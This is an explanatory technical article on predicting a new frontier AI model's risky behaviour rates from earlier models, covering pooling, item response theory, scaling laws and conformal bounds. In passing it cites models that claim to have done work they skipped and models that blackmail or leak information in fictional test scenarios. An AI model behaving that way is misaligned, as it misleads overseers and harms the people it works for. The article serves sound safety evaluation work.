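# Predicting the safety of a new frontier AI model from earlier models

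## Predicting a new model's behaviour from earlier models

Predicting the safety of a new AI model from earlier ones means using what developers know about existing models, from tests and real use, to estimate how often an unreleased model will do something harmful or unwanted. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The hardest cases are frontier models, the most capable of their time. The quantity to predict is usually a risky behaviour rate, the share of a specified set of interactions in which a model does a specified harmful or unwanted thing, such as helping with a violent crime or falsely telling a user that it ran a check.

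A developer deciding whether to release a new model has many results from earlier models and few from the new one. Testing the new model alone is slow when the behaviour is rare. If 300 test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, for one behaviour under one set of conditions. Earlier models can supply some of the missing evidence, for instance through partial pooling, which combines a model's own data with the pattern across other models. If the new model does not exist yet, earlier models are the only evidence available. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that people can test existing models directly but can only infer the capabilities of future ones.

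Comparisons of this kind already influence release decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model, concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable one. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives such a judgement legal consequences. It reduces several duties, including the duty to bring in outside evaluators, for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer can then do much less testing, which is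 justified only if the two models really are alike.

### Why the model is the unit that counts

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives 100,000 prompts to each of ten earlier models and counts 1,000 failures in total. Treating the million answers as independent observations gives a failure rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.094% to 0.106%. But if five of the models failed 20 times each and the other five failed 180 times each, their rates are 0.02% and 0.18%, all outside the interval. The interval is for the average rate of these ten models on similar prompts. The next model's rate could differ from that average by much more than the width of the interval, and the developer has only ten models from which to estimate how much rates vary between models.

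Psychologists who use language models in place of human participants face the same problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from one model version all come from the same network and training, so counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

A little algebra shows how much more prompts can help. Let the true rates of models scatter around a common mean with variance τ², and let a single answer add sampling noise with variance σ². A developer who tests *n* earlier models on *m* prompts each, and uses their average as the prediction for a new one, makes an expected squared error of

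τ² + τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*).

More prompts shrink only the last term, so with ten models and unlimited prompts the error is still 1.1τ². More models shrink both the second and last terms, but not the first, which reflects how far the new model departs from the average. Reducing the first term requires information about the new model.

The developer also has to estimate τ², and a handful of models gives a poor estimate. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of student writing, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each, for a total of 7,200 grades. The variance from run to run is estimated at 0.108, with a 95% interval from 0.104 to 0.112. The variance in severity between models is estimated at 0.077, but its interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136 because it rests on only three models. Repeated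 runs also add little reliability. On a scale from 0 to 1, five runs of a single model raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while one run of each of three models raises it to 0.87. These figures do not carry over to safety tests, because the models act as graders and the data are artificial, but the difficulty of estimating variance between models from only a few of them does. Kishore allows an analyst to treat the models as a fixed set if the claim concerns only those models, but a release forecast always concerns a model outside the set.

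Real safety data also contain many observations from few models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from only four deployments. For each behaviour, one of its comparison methods fits a straight line to data from three earlier models, relating test results to rates in real use on logarithmic scales. A line has two adjustable numbers, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating how far models fall from it.

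Part of the remedy is to state what a result is supposed to generalise to. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across all similar questions, which needs a wider interval. Its example covers 22 models but generalises only across questions. A forecast for a new model has to generalise across models too.

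### What a checkable prediction must state

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes that developers predict the results of evaluations before running them and that a judge grade the predictions. A developer who did little better than chance would have shown a poor understanding of how the model's behaviour carries over to new conditions, and a regulator might then ask for more testing or delay the release. Chan is unsure whether the exercise would be worth the effort, because a developer could run more evaluations instead, and perhaps nobody can predict the results well. Chan's forecasters use initial tests of the same model, while this section is about forecasts based on earlier models, but in both cases someone other than the forecaster must be able to check whether the prediction was right.

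"A rate of 0.1%" is too vague for that. Whoever checks it needs to know:

- which behaviour counts, and how to count it. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with a fixed automated grader for each that labelled only the last reply in a conversation. A stricter grader would report a higher rate on the same replies.
- which interactions make up the total. The OpenAI study used ChatGPT traffic from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe the remaining slice.
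- which version of the model, and with which settings. One model may exist in several versions with different tools, fine-tuning and safeguards, and when the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* compares models, "model" means a single version. The settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user writes anything.
- which deployment. A chat assistant and a coding agent may run on the same model and still meet quite different requests.
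- which period. The OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking covered the time from 7 to 21 days after release. Usage drifts and developers adjust system prompts, so a rate for those two weeks need not hold half a year later.

It also helps to record when the forecaster made the prediction and what they had seen by then. Williams and colleagues filed their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release and revised them after it, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

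### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model may be able to write working malware and yet decline almost every request for it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The EU code lists the two separately as sources of risk, with offensive cyber skills and long-horizon planning among the capabilities, and discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate" among the propensities. How often a model behaves in a risky way usually depends on both its capability and its propensity for that behaviour.

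Capability and propensity also call for different mathematics. In standard test theory, more ability always means a better chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives each task a lower and an upper limit on a propensity scale, and a system does well when its propensity lies between them. An assistant can fail some tasks by being too cautious and others by not being cautious enough. The study found that among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. According to Romero and colleagues, the researchers produced different levels of a propensity by changing the prompt. So even an excellent forecast of a new model's capability can leave it unclear how the model will tend to behave, and a change of settings can shift that tendency without retraining.

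### Populations, span and shift

The population of models is the set of earlier models whose results go into the prediction, for example twelve chat models that one company released over three years, all tested on the same 5,000 requests. The choice of population affects how the new model is judged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, set by its larger Opus and Mythos models. It also rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 is therefore a step up in both capability and risk compared with its predecessors, although its capability is unremarkable compared with the company's strongest models.

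Analysts often summarize many test results as a few traits, which are unobserved quantities such as general capability or refusal strictness. The span of a population of models is the range of traits and trait combinations that its members cover. If the weak models in a population refuse few requests and the strong models refuse many, a strong model that refuses few lies outside the span, even though some earlier models are as strong and others refuse as few requests.

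Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering the models leaves the joint distribution of their data Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ unchanged, where Z₁, …, Zₙ are the data on the earlier models and Zₙ₊₁ the data on the new one. If nineteen earlier models and a new one all have different rates, then under exchangeability the new model has a one in twenty chance of having the highest. If rates have fallen with nearly every release, its chance is much smaller, and someone who saw the rates without the dates could make a good guess at which model was newest. Exchangeability does not require independence, since shared training data could push all twenty rates up together without violating it. Conformal prediction, a way to turn past errors into an interval, relies on exchangeability, and *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) names it as the single assumption behind the method's guarantee.

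Exchangeability can fail through covariate shift or conditional shift, among other ways. Write *x* for a model's measured traits and *y* for its risky behaviour rate. Under covariate shift, the distribution of *x* changes, but the distribution of *y* for a given *x* stays the same. For example, suppose most earlier models scored between 40 and 60 on a capability test and new ones score between 55 and 70, but new models that score 58 invent citations about as often as earlier models with that score did. Under conditional shift, the distribution of *y* for a given *x* changes. For example, a new model might match an older one on capability and refusal strictness but claim more often to have done work that it skipped, because its developer rewarded finished tasks more heavily in training.

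A developer can use the new model's trait scores to detect covariate shift before release, but not conditional shift. To detect conditional shift, the developer has to measure the behaviour itself or a further trait that explains the change.

Interpolation means predicting the behaviour of a model within the range of earlier models, and extrapolation means predicting the behaviour of one outside it. If earlier models' capability scores run from 40 to 70, a forecast for a model scoring 62 is interpolation and a forecast for one scoring 80 is extrapolation. The forecast at 80 depends on the shape of curve the analyst assumed, because no earlier model scored high enough to check the curve there. A developer whose new model is more capable than all its predecessors has to extrapolate at least on capability.

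Even a very regular pattern may not hold beyond the range of earlier models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examines an 84-by-133 table of public benchmark scores and finds that two underlying factors capture the dominant variation between models. The paper says this describes current models and isn't guaranteed to hold for future releases, where a third factor may emerge. Interpolation is safer, but it doesn't protect against conditional shift, because the model that claims to have done work it skipped could fall in the middle of the earlier models' range.

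### An example with nineteen models

A small case makes the arithmetic of forecasting easier to follow. All its numbers are invented.

A developer has fitted a predictor to one set of earlier models and kept nineteen others, the calibration models, out of the fitting. The developer uses the calibration models only to measure the predictor's error, by comparing each model's predicted risky behaviour rate with its measured rate. Each calibration model also has a standardised capability score, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores sit at the 5th, 10th, 15th and so on up to the 95th percentile of a normal distribution. They run from −1.645 for the least capable model, through 0 for the tenth, to 1.645 for the most capable, and are closer together in the middle than towards the ends.

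The predictor gives the new model a risky behaviour rate of 0.1%, or one interaction in a thousand. How useful the nineteen past errors are for judging that figure depends partly on the new model's capability score. A score of 1 would fall between those of the sixteenth and seventeenth calibration models, 0.84 and 1.04, while a score of 2.5 would be well above the nineteenth's, in a range where the developer has no record of the predictor's performance.

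## Building a predictor from earlier models

A predictor estimates a new model's rate of risky behaviour from the results of earlier models and any measurements the developer has made on the new one. The simplest kind moves the new model's measured rate towards the average rate of the earlier models. More complex ones predict the rate from the model's traits.

### Partial pooling

Suppose a new model answers 200 test prompts without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate *p* at which it would have a 5% chance of doing so. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 shows that *p* is about 1.5%.

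Partial pooling brings in the earlier models through a prior distribution, which states how plausible each rate is before testing starts. A convenient prior for rates is the Beta(*f*, *c*) distribution, which carries about as much weight as a past record of *f* failures and *c* clean answers. Its mean is *f*/(*f* + *c*). After *k* failures in *n* new prompts it becomes Beta(*f* + *k*, *c* + *n* − *k*), with mean

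(*f* + *k*)/(*f* + *c* + *n*).

If the developer uses the earlier models to set a Beta(1, 999) prior on the new model's failure rate, the prior mean is 0.1%. After 200 clean answers from the new model, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 1199), and its 95% upper bound falls to about 0.25%. Without the earlier models, the developer would need about 1,200 clean answers to get a bound that low.

Most of the improvement comes from the prior. The prior alone gives a bound of 0.30%, and testing the new model lowers it only to 0.25%. In the formula for the mean, the new model's results have a weight of 200/1,200, or one sixth.

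Pooling works well if the new model resembles the earlier ones. If its true failure rate is instead 1%, it still has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing all 200 prompts, and the developer then reports a bound that is a quarter of the true rate. A few failures don't fix this. A model with a 1% rate fails twice in 200 prompts on average, and after two failures the pooled bound is still only 0.52%. It takes seven failures to lift the bound above 1%, and such a model fails seven or more times in less than 1% of tests, so the pooled bound is almost always too low for it.

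One fix is to use a prior that allows for unusual models. The developer could give 90% of the weight to Beta(1, 999) and 10% to Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. The table compares the resulting upper bounds.

| Failures in 200 prompts | New model's data only | Beta(1, 999) prior | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49% | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| 1 | 2.35% | 0.40% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 3.11% | 0.52% | 1.68% |

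The mixed prior has very little downside when the model passes every prompt, and observed failures quickly outweigh it. It doesn't help when a model with a 1% failure rate happens to pass all 200 prompts. Someone also has to choose the 10%, and the earlier models may provide little evidence for what it should be.

### How little a few models reveal about the spread

Beta(1, 999) implies that only about one model in 23,000 has a rate above 1%. Ten earlier models, all below 1%, are far too few to support such a strong claim. If they are independent draws from the population of models, the calculation that gave 1.5% for 200 clean prompts gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of models above 1%.

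Analysts usually get further by assuming a shape for the spread, such as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose five earlier models have rates centred on 0.1%, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of two), and the developer ran so many prompts that each model's rate is known exactly. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation still runs from 0.18 to 0.86. About one new model in 2,300 would have a rate above 1% if the true value were 0.3, and one in eight would if it were 0.86. With ten models and the same estimate, the top of the interval would fall to 0.55, at which one new model in 30 would exceed 1%. More prompts would not narrow these intervals, which is the same difficulty that Kishore's three simulated graders illustrated.

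Statistical theory gives some guidance on when pooling pays. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, study *d* groups with *n* noisy measurements each, where the noise and the group effects both have variance 1 and any two group effects have correlation ρ. Pulling each group's average towards the overall average gives a total expected squared error of

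*d*/*n* − (*d* − 3)/(*n*(1 + *n*(1 − ρ))).

The first term is the error from using each group's own average, so under these assumptions pooling always lowers the total. Pooling helps most when each model has little data. For ten groups with a correlation of 0.9, it removes 64% of the error with one measurement per group, 35% with ten, and 6% with a hundred.

However, the formula sums the error over all groups, while a release decision concerns one model. Pooling can improve the estimates for nine ordinary models but worsen the estimate for an unusual tenth model, which is the one that matters in safety work.

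The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a family of hierarchical models, in which answers sit inside questions, questions inside subject areas, and several AI models answer the same questions. A version for failure rates would be

logit(*p*) = α + *u*, with *u* drawn from Normal(0, τ²).

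Here logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. On that scale, α is the population average and *u* is one model's deviation from it. The analyst fits α, τ and every model's *u* together. The fewer answers a model has, the further its estimate moves from its own data towards α. The forecast for a model with no answers is the whole distribution around α. The analyst can add levels for developers or model families, so that four related models from one company do not count as four independent draws.

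Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), compares it with simpler methods on question-answering tests and on a test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. When the researchers varied the amount of agent data, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps changed about a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Both papers show better estimates for models the researchers had already run, which is a step short of forecasting. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement lists prediction across related tasks, and from automated tests to real-world studies, among possible future extensions.

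Pooling towards a single average also ignores anything the developer knows about how the new model differs from the old ones. Adding traits changes the formula to

logit(*p*) = α + β · θ + *u*,

where θ holds the model's traits and β says how the rate changes with each of them. The estimate now moves towards the rate expected of models with similar traits, and τ² covers only the variation that the traits leave unexplained.

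### Inferring traits from test answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, infers traits from the pattern of answers to many test items. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model with trait θ answers an item safely is

P(safe) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difficulty *b* is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely, and the discrimination *a* sets how sharply that chance changes around that level. For an item with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, models with traits of 0, 1 and 2 answer safely 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item barely distinguishes those models.

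Once the analyst has fitted the item parameters to earlier models, a short test of the new model gives an estimate of θ, and the formula then predicts the model's answers to the remaining items. The same fit can flag a model whose answers are too improbable given its estimated θ. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this method on eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They repeatedly fitted the item parameters on a random 75% of the models and predicted the full scores of the rest. On three benchmarks, ten items chosen to suit each model gave errors 18–34% lower than ten random items. With 50 items, the advantage disappeared on five of the eight benchmarks. Because the split was random, most held-out models had close contemporaries among the models used for fitting. The researchers note that the same items may not stay informative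 for future models.

Even 192 models are few compared with human testing, where thousands of people may take the same test. If an item happens to separate the available models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. To see how much this mattered, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Priors that pulled extreme item parameters inwards raised this to 68%.

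Rare failures are harder to predict. The information that one answer gives about θ is *a*²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model is equally likely to answer safely or unsafely. When a model answers an item safely 99.9% of the time, the information is about 250 times smaller than that maximum. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter formula separately to six safety benchmarks and could still rank models whose raw scores nearly tied. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But a score of 0.999 on 1,000 prompts means a single failure, so the top of that ranking depends on very few answers. A predicted failure rate of 0.1% also depends on the curve having the right shape in its far tail, while most of the data come from the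 middle.

### Observational scaling laws

A similar idea works with whole benchmarks in place of single items. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Researchers usually fit them within one model family, which may have only three to five members. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a version that covers many families at once. They assumed that a short list of capabilities, the vector *S*, accounts for a model's results:

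*B*ᵢ ≈ γᵢ · *S*

logit(*E*) ≈ β · *S* + α

*S* ≈ *t* log *C* + *v*

*B*ᵢ is the model's error on standard benchmark *i*, *E* is the error the analyst wants to predict on a harder task, and *C* is the model's training compute. The coefficients γᵢ, β and α are the same for all models, while *t* and *v* are specific to each model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The logit in the middle line makes the predicted error follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1.

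For a model that already exists, the first two lines are enough to calculate *S* from the standard benchmark results and then read off *E*. The third line is for a model the developer is still planning. It needs values of *t* and *v*, which the developer may not know yet if it has changed its training recipe.

Ruan and colleagues estimated *S* with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which models' scores vary most. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They then fitted curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. Their method predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, much more accurately than predictions from training compute alone. It also predicted the scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on tests of AI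 agents from the scores of much weaker models. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with good results. Fitting the curves to 12 models chosen to cover the capability space worked nearly as well as using all 47, so a varied set of models may help a developer more than a larger one.

These successes were in predicting capability scores, and Ruan and colleagues measured accuracy as squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, predicting a 0.1% failure rate when the true rate is 1% gives a squared error of only 0.00008. On the logit scale the two rates are 2.3 units apart, and an error of one unit turns 0.1% into either 0.27% or 0.04%. A method could predict capability scores very accurately and still be too imprecise to predict rates of rare misbehaviour.

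Later work examined what the components measure. This is a question of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The first principal component explained at least 73% of the variance in every fit, and in a typical fit it correlated with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.53). Kearns concluded that this component is largely a proxy for size, and proposed a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences several latent capabilities and these produce the scores, with some measurement error.

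A conventional factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variance. The new model found two large factors, with 41% and 36%. The size term may contribute little to this difference, because a version without it that used the same logit scale found almost the same factors.

Kearns also tested prediction on each task in turn, by estimating capabilities from the other 18 tasks, learning how the task depended on them from the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error on the logit scale was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. The thesis is therefore a stronger reason to interpret traits carefully than to switch methods.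 If "general capability" is mostly size, a predictor will treat a small model with high scores just like a large one, and their behaviour may differ in ways that the scores do not show.

### What safety tests have in common

Capability seems to have one dominant trait, but a factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is evidence that safety does not, so a single safety score for each model may not be enough for prediction. They estimated one trait per benchmark for each model, then looked for factors common to these traits across the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

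They named the three factors after the benchmarks that make them up:

- Refusal strictness combines three benchmarks of harmful requests with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. Models that do well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.
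- Truthfulness rests on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01.
- Contextual harm rests on AdvBench and the medical benchmark Health-ORSC. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The case for at least two factors is strong. The third is less certain, because some of the researchers' statistical criteria favoured three factors and others favoured two. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by string matching, a search for set phrases, so part of what they share could be the scoring method.

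Averaging the benchmarks discards much of this structure. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 75% and answers 70%. Both average 72.5%, but model B complies with harmful requests five times as often. A predictor based only on the average would make the same prediction for both. If the benchmark set contains more tests of harmful requests than of harmless ones, a developer could also raise the average by making a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

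When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the unadjusted scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that a higher score meant stricter refusal on all three benchmarks, raised the correlation to 0.96. Doing well on one safety test can even predict doing badly on another. Across the whole suite, TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.56 with one of the harmful-request benchmarks.

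*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that some supposed safety scores mostly track capability. The researchers built a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' scores on tests that had been presented as measures of safety or alignment. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, both of which measure how well answers suit people's preferences. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. A score that mostly tracks capability is easy to predict for a more capable model, but the developer learns little from the prediction about harms that do not shrink as capability grows.

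### Patterns from too few models

A predictor also needs the relationships between traits and behaviour to be real, and those found in a small set of models often are not. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. An apparent trade-off among the first seven models disappeared with 18. The rank correlation between recognising harmless records of agent activity, measured by R-Judge, and avoiding harmful tasks, measured by AgentHarm, went from −0.64 to +0.02.

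Chance could explain the first result. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Standard theory predicts about the same share for two unrelated quantities measured on seven models, and about 3% for 18 models. The later correlation is also uncertain, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out. With so few models, Wang and colleagues found no statistical support for any common safety factor. That does not contradict the three factors found among 134 models, because the benchmarks were different and a real pattern could easily go undetected in 18 models.

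The measured correlation between capability and safety also depended on which models were included. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on two knowledge tests were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation was −0.16, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true relationship may not have changed. A developer who had fitted a line to the first 21 models would have predicted steadily worse behaviour from more knowledgeable ones.

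Models with similar knowledge scores also behaved differently depending on the developer. Among the more knowledgeable models, the share of safe decisions in the blackmail and leaking scenarios ranged from 1% to 100%. This is a reason to include a developer level in a hierarchical statistical model, even if each developer contributes only a few AI models.

Some benchmark scores are poor inputs because of how they are calculated. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. Of the 18 models compared, the smallest Llama model had the best AgentHarm score and the worst score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge. More competent successors to that model could get lower AgentHarm scores even if they attempted harmful tasks no more often. On R-Judge, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.690, which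 is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

A developer can estimate traits from the hundreds of public models that have been tested on standard benchmarks. To learn how those traits relate to a particular risky behaviour, the developer needs models for which it also knows the rate of that behaviour. For behaviour in real use, there may be only a handful of such models, as in the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues.

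The number of earlier models limits how many traits a predictor can use. Suppose the developer fits a linear relationship with *q* traits to *n* earlier models, the traits follow a normal distribution, and the new model comes from the same population. Then the fitted relationship has a lower expected squared error than the average of the earlier models only if the traits explain more than *q*/(*n* − 2) of the variance between models. With 40 earlier models, three traits need to explain more than about 8% of it. With ten, three traits need to explain more than 37.5%, while a single trait needs to explain more than 12.5%. A developer with ten comparable models may therefore predict better from one trait, chosen in advance, than from all three that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified.

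## Putting an interval around the prediction

A predictor fitted to earlier models gives a single rate for the new one. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much higher the true rate could plausibly be. Conformal prediction uses the predictor's past errors to put an interval around the predicted rate. It works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, although a poor predictor will produce a wide interval.

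### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, treats each model as one data point:

1. Divide the earlier models into two sets. Fit the predictor to the first set and then leave it unchanged. The second set contains the *n* calibration models.
2. Predict the rate of each calibration model, using only the kinds of information that will be available for the new model.
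3. Calculate each error as log₁₀(measured rate) − log₁₀(predicted rate). An error of +0.3 means that the model misbehaved about twice as often as predicted.
4. Choose a coverage level 1 − α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Add that error to the logarithm of the new model's predicted rate, and convert the sum back to a rate. This is the upper bound.

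In the example with nineteen calibration models, the predicted rate for the new model was 0.1%, which is −3 on the log₁₀ scale. Suppose the largest calibration error is +0.6 and the second largest is +0.4. For 95% coverage, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the developer takes the largest error. The bound is −3 + 0.6 = −2.4, or about 0.4%. For 90% coverage, *k* is 18, so the developer takes the second-largest error, and the bound is −2.6, or about 0.25%.

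The errors keep their signs because a developer worries mainly about underestimating the rate. Absolute errors would give the interval a lower end as well. Zero has no logarithm, so if a model has no observed failures, the developer could add half a failure to every model's count, as long as the new model's count is adjusted too.

### Why the bound holds

Let *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ be the calibration errors and *E*ₙ₊₁ the new model's error, which is still unknown. None of these *n* + 1 models influenced the predictor. If the models are exchangeable, their errors are too, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. Assuming no ties, it falls below the *k*-th smallest calibration error exactly when its own rank is *k* or lower. Therefore

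P(*E*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *k*-th smallest calibration error) = *k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality holds because *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties can only increase the coverage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the same intuition for the general method. If someone sees all *n* + 1 results in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. The paper's framework also covers versions that weight earlier models unequally.

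The proof depends entirely on exchangeability, but doesn't require the predictor to be good or the errors to follow a bell curve. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating the method as a test of exchangeability. In the nineteen-model example, the test would reject exchangeability at the 5% level if the new model's rate were above 0.4%. If the model's true rate turns out to be 1%, either a one-in-twenty event has happened or the new model was not exchangeable with the earlier ones, and a single result can't show which.

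### How the number of models limits the coverage level

The required rank *k* can't exceed *n*, because there are only *n* calibration errors. This means that (*n* + 1)(1 − α) must be at most *n*, which simplifies to

*n* ≥ 1/α − 1.

A finite one-sided bound therefore needs at least 19 calibration models for 95% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the method returns an infinite error, so the upper bound on the rate is 100%. A finite bound from *n* calibration models can have coverage of at most *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 91% for ten models and 75% for three. A two-sided interval with half of α on each side needs 39 models for 95% coverage.

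These numbers exclude the models used to fit the predictor. Full conformal prediction doesn't need a separate set of models for fitting. It tries each possible rate for the new model, refits the predictor with that rate included, and keeps the rate if the new model's error is not unusually large compared with the others. The developer then needs at least 19 earlier models in total for a 95% interval, but this method takes much more computation.

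No developer has anything close to 999 comparable earlier models, so none can get a distribution-free bound at 99.9% for a new frontier model. Adding other companies' models would increase the count but make exchangeability harder to defend.

### What coverage means

Coverage of 95% means that if a developer could repeatedly draw nineteen calibration models and a new model from the same population, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. For a particular set of calibration models, the share of new models under the bound may be lower. The bound in the example uses the largest of nineteen errors. If the errors are independent, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all nineteen come from the lowest 90% of the population's errors. In that case, more than 10% of new models would exceed the bound.

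Coverage is also an average over ordinary and dangerous models. Suppose one model in twenty has a hidden flaw that makes its error larger than that of any model without the flaw, and that models are independent draws. With nineteen calibration models, the 95% bound then fails for about 64% of the flawed models and 2% of the others, but the overall failure rate is still exactly 5%. With more calibration models, the bound fails for nearly all the flawed models, because it settles close to the boundary between the two groups' errors.

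Less extreme differences between models cause the same problem. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) simulated outcomes whose random noise was five times larger at one end of a measured trait's range than at the other. Intervals of constant width with an 80% target covered 80% of outcomes overall, but the simulation's settings imply that they missed about 4% of outcomes where the noise was lowest and about two thirds where it was highest. If a predictor of misbehaviour makes its largest errors on the most capable models, its average coverage will be higher than its coverage for the next frontier release.

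A stronger guarantee would be 95% coverage for models with any given traits. Tibshirani and colleagues show that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution without giving uselessly wide intervals. A partial remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how large errors usually are for models with similar traits. When Lee and colleagues did this, the standard deviation of the miss rate across their simulated cases fell from about 26 percentage points to 5. However, they estimated the size of the noise from 500 groups of data, and a developer with 20 or 30 earlier models could estimate it only roughly.

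Lee and colleagues also developed a method with a stronger guarantee. It limits the average squared miss rate, which gives high miss rates more weight. In the simulation with uneven noise, the method widened the constant-width intervals until they missed only 10% of outcomes on average. To give a finite bound at the 95% level, it needs at least 399 calibration models, each measured at least twice.

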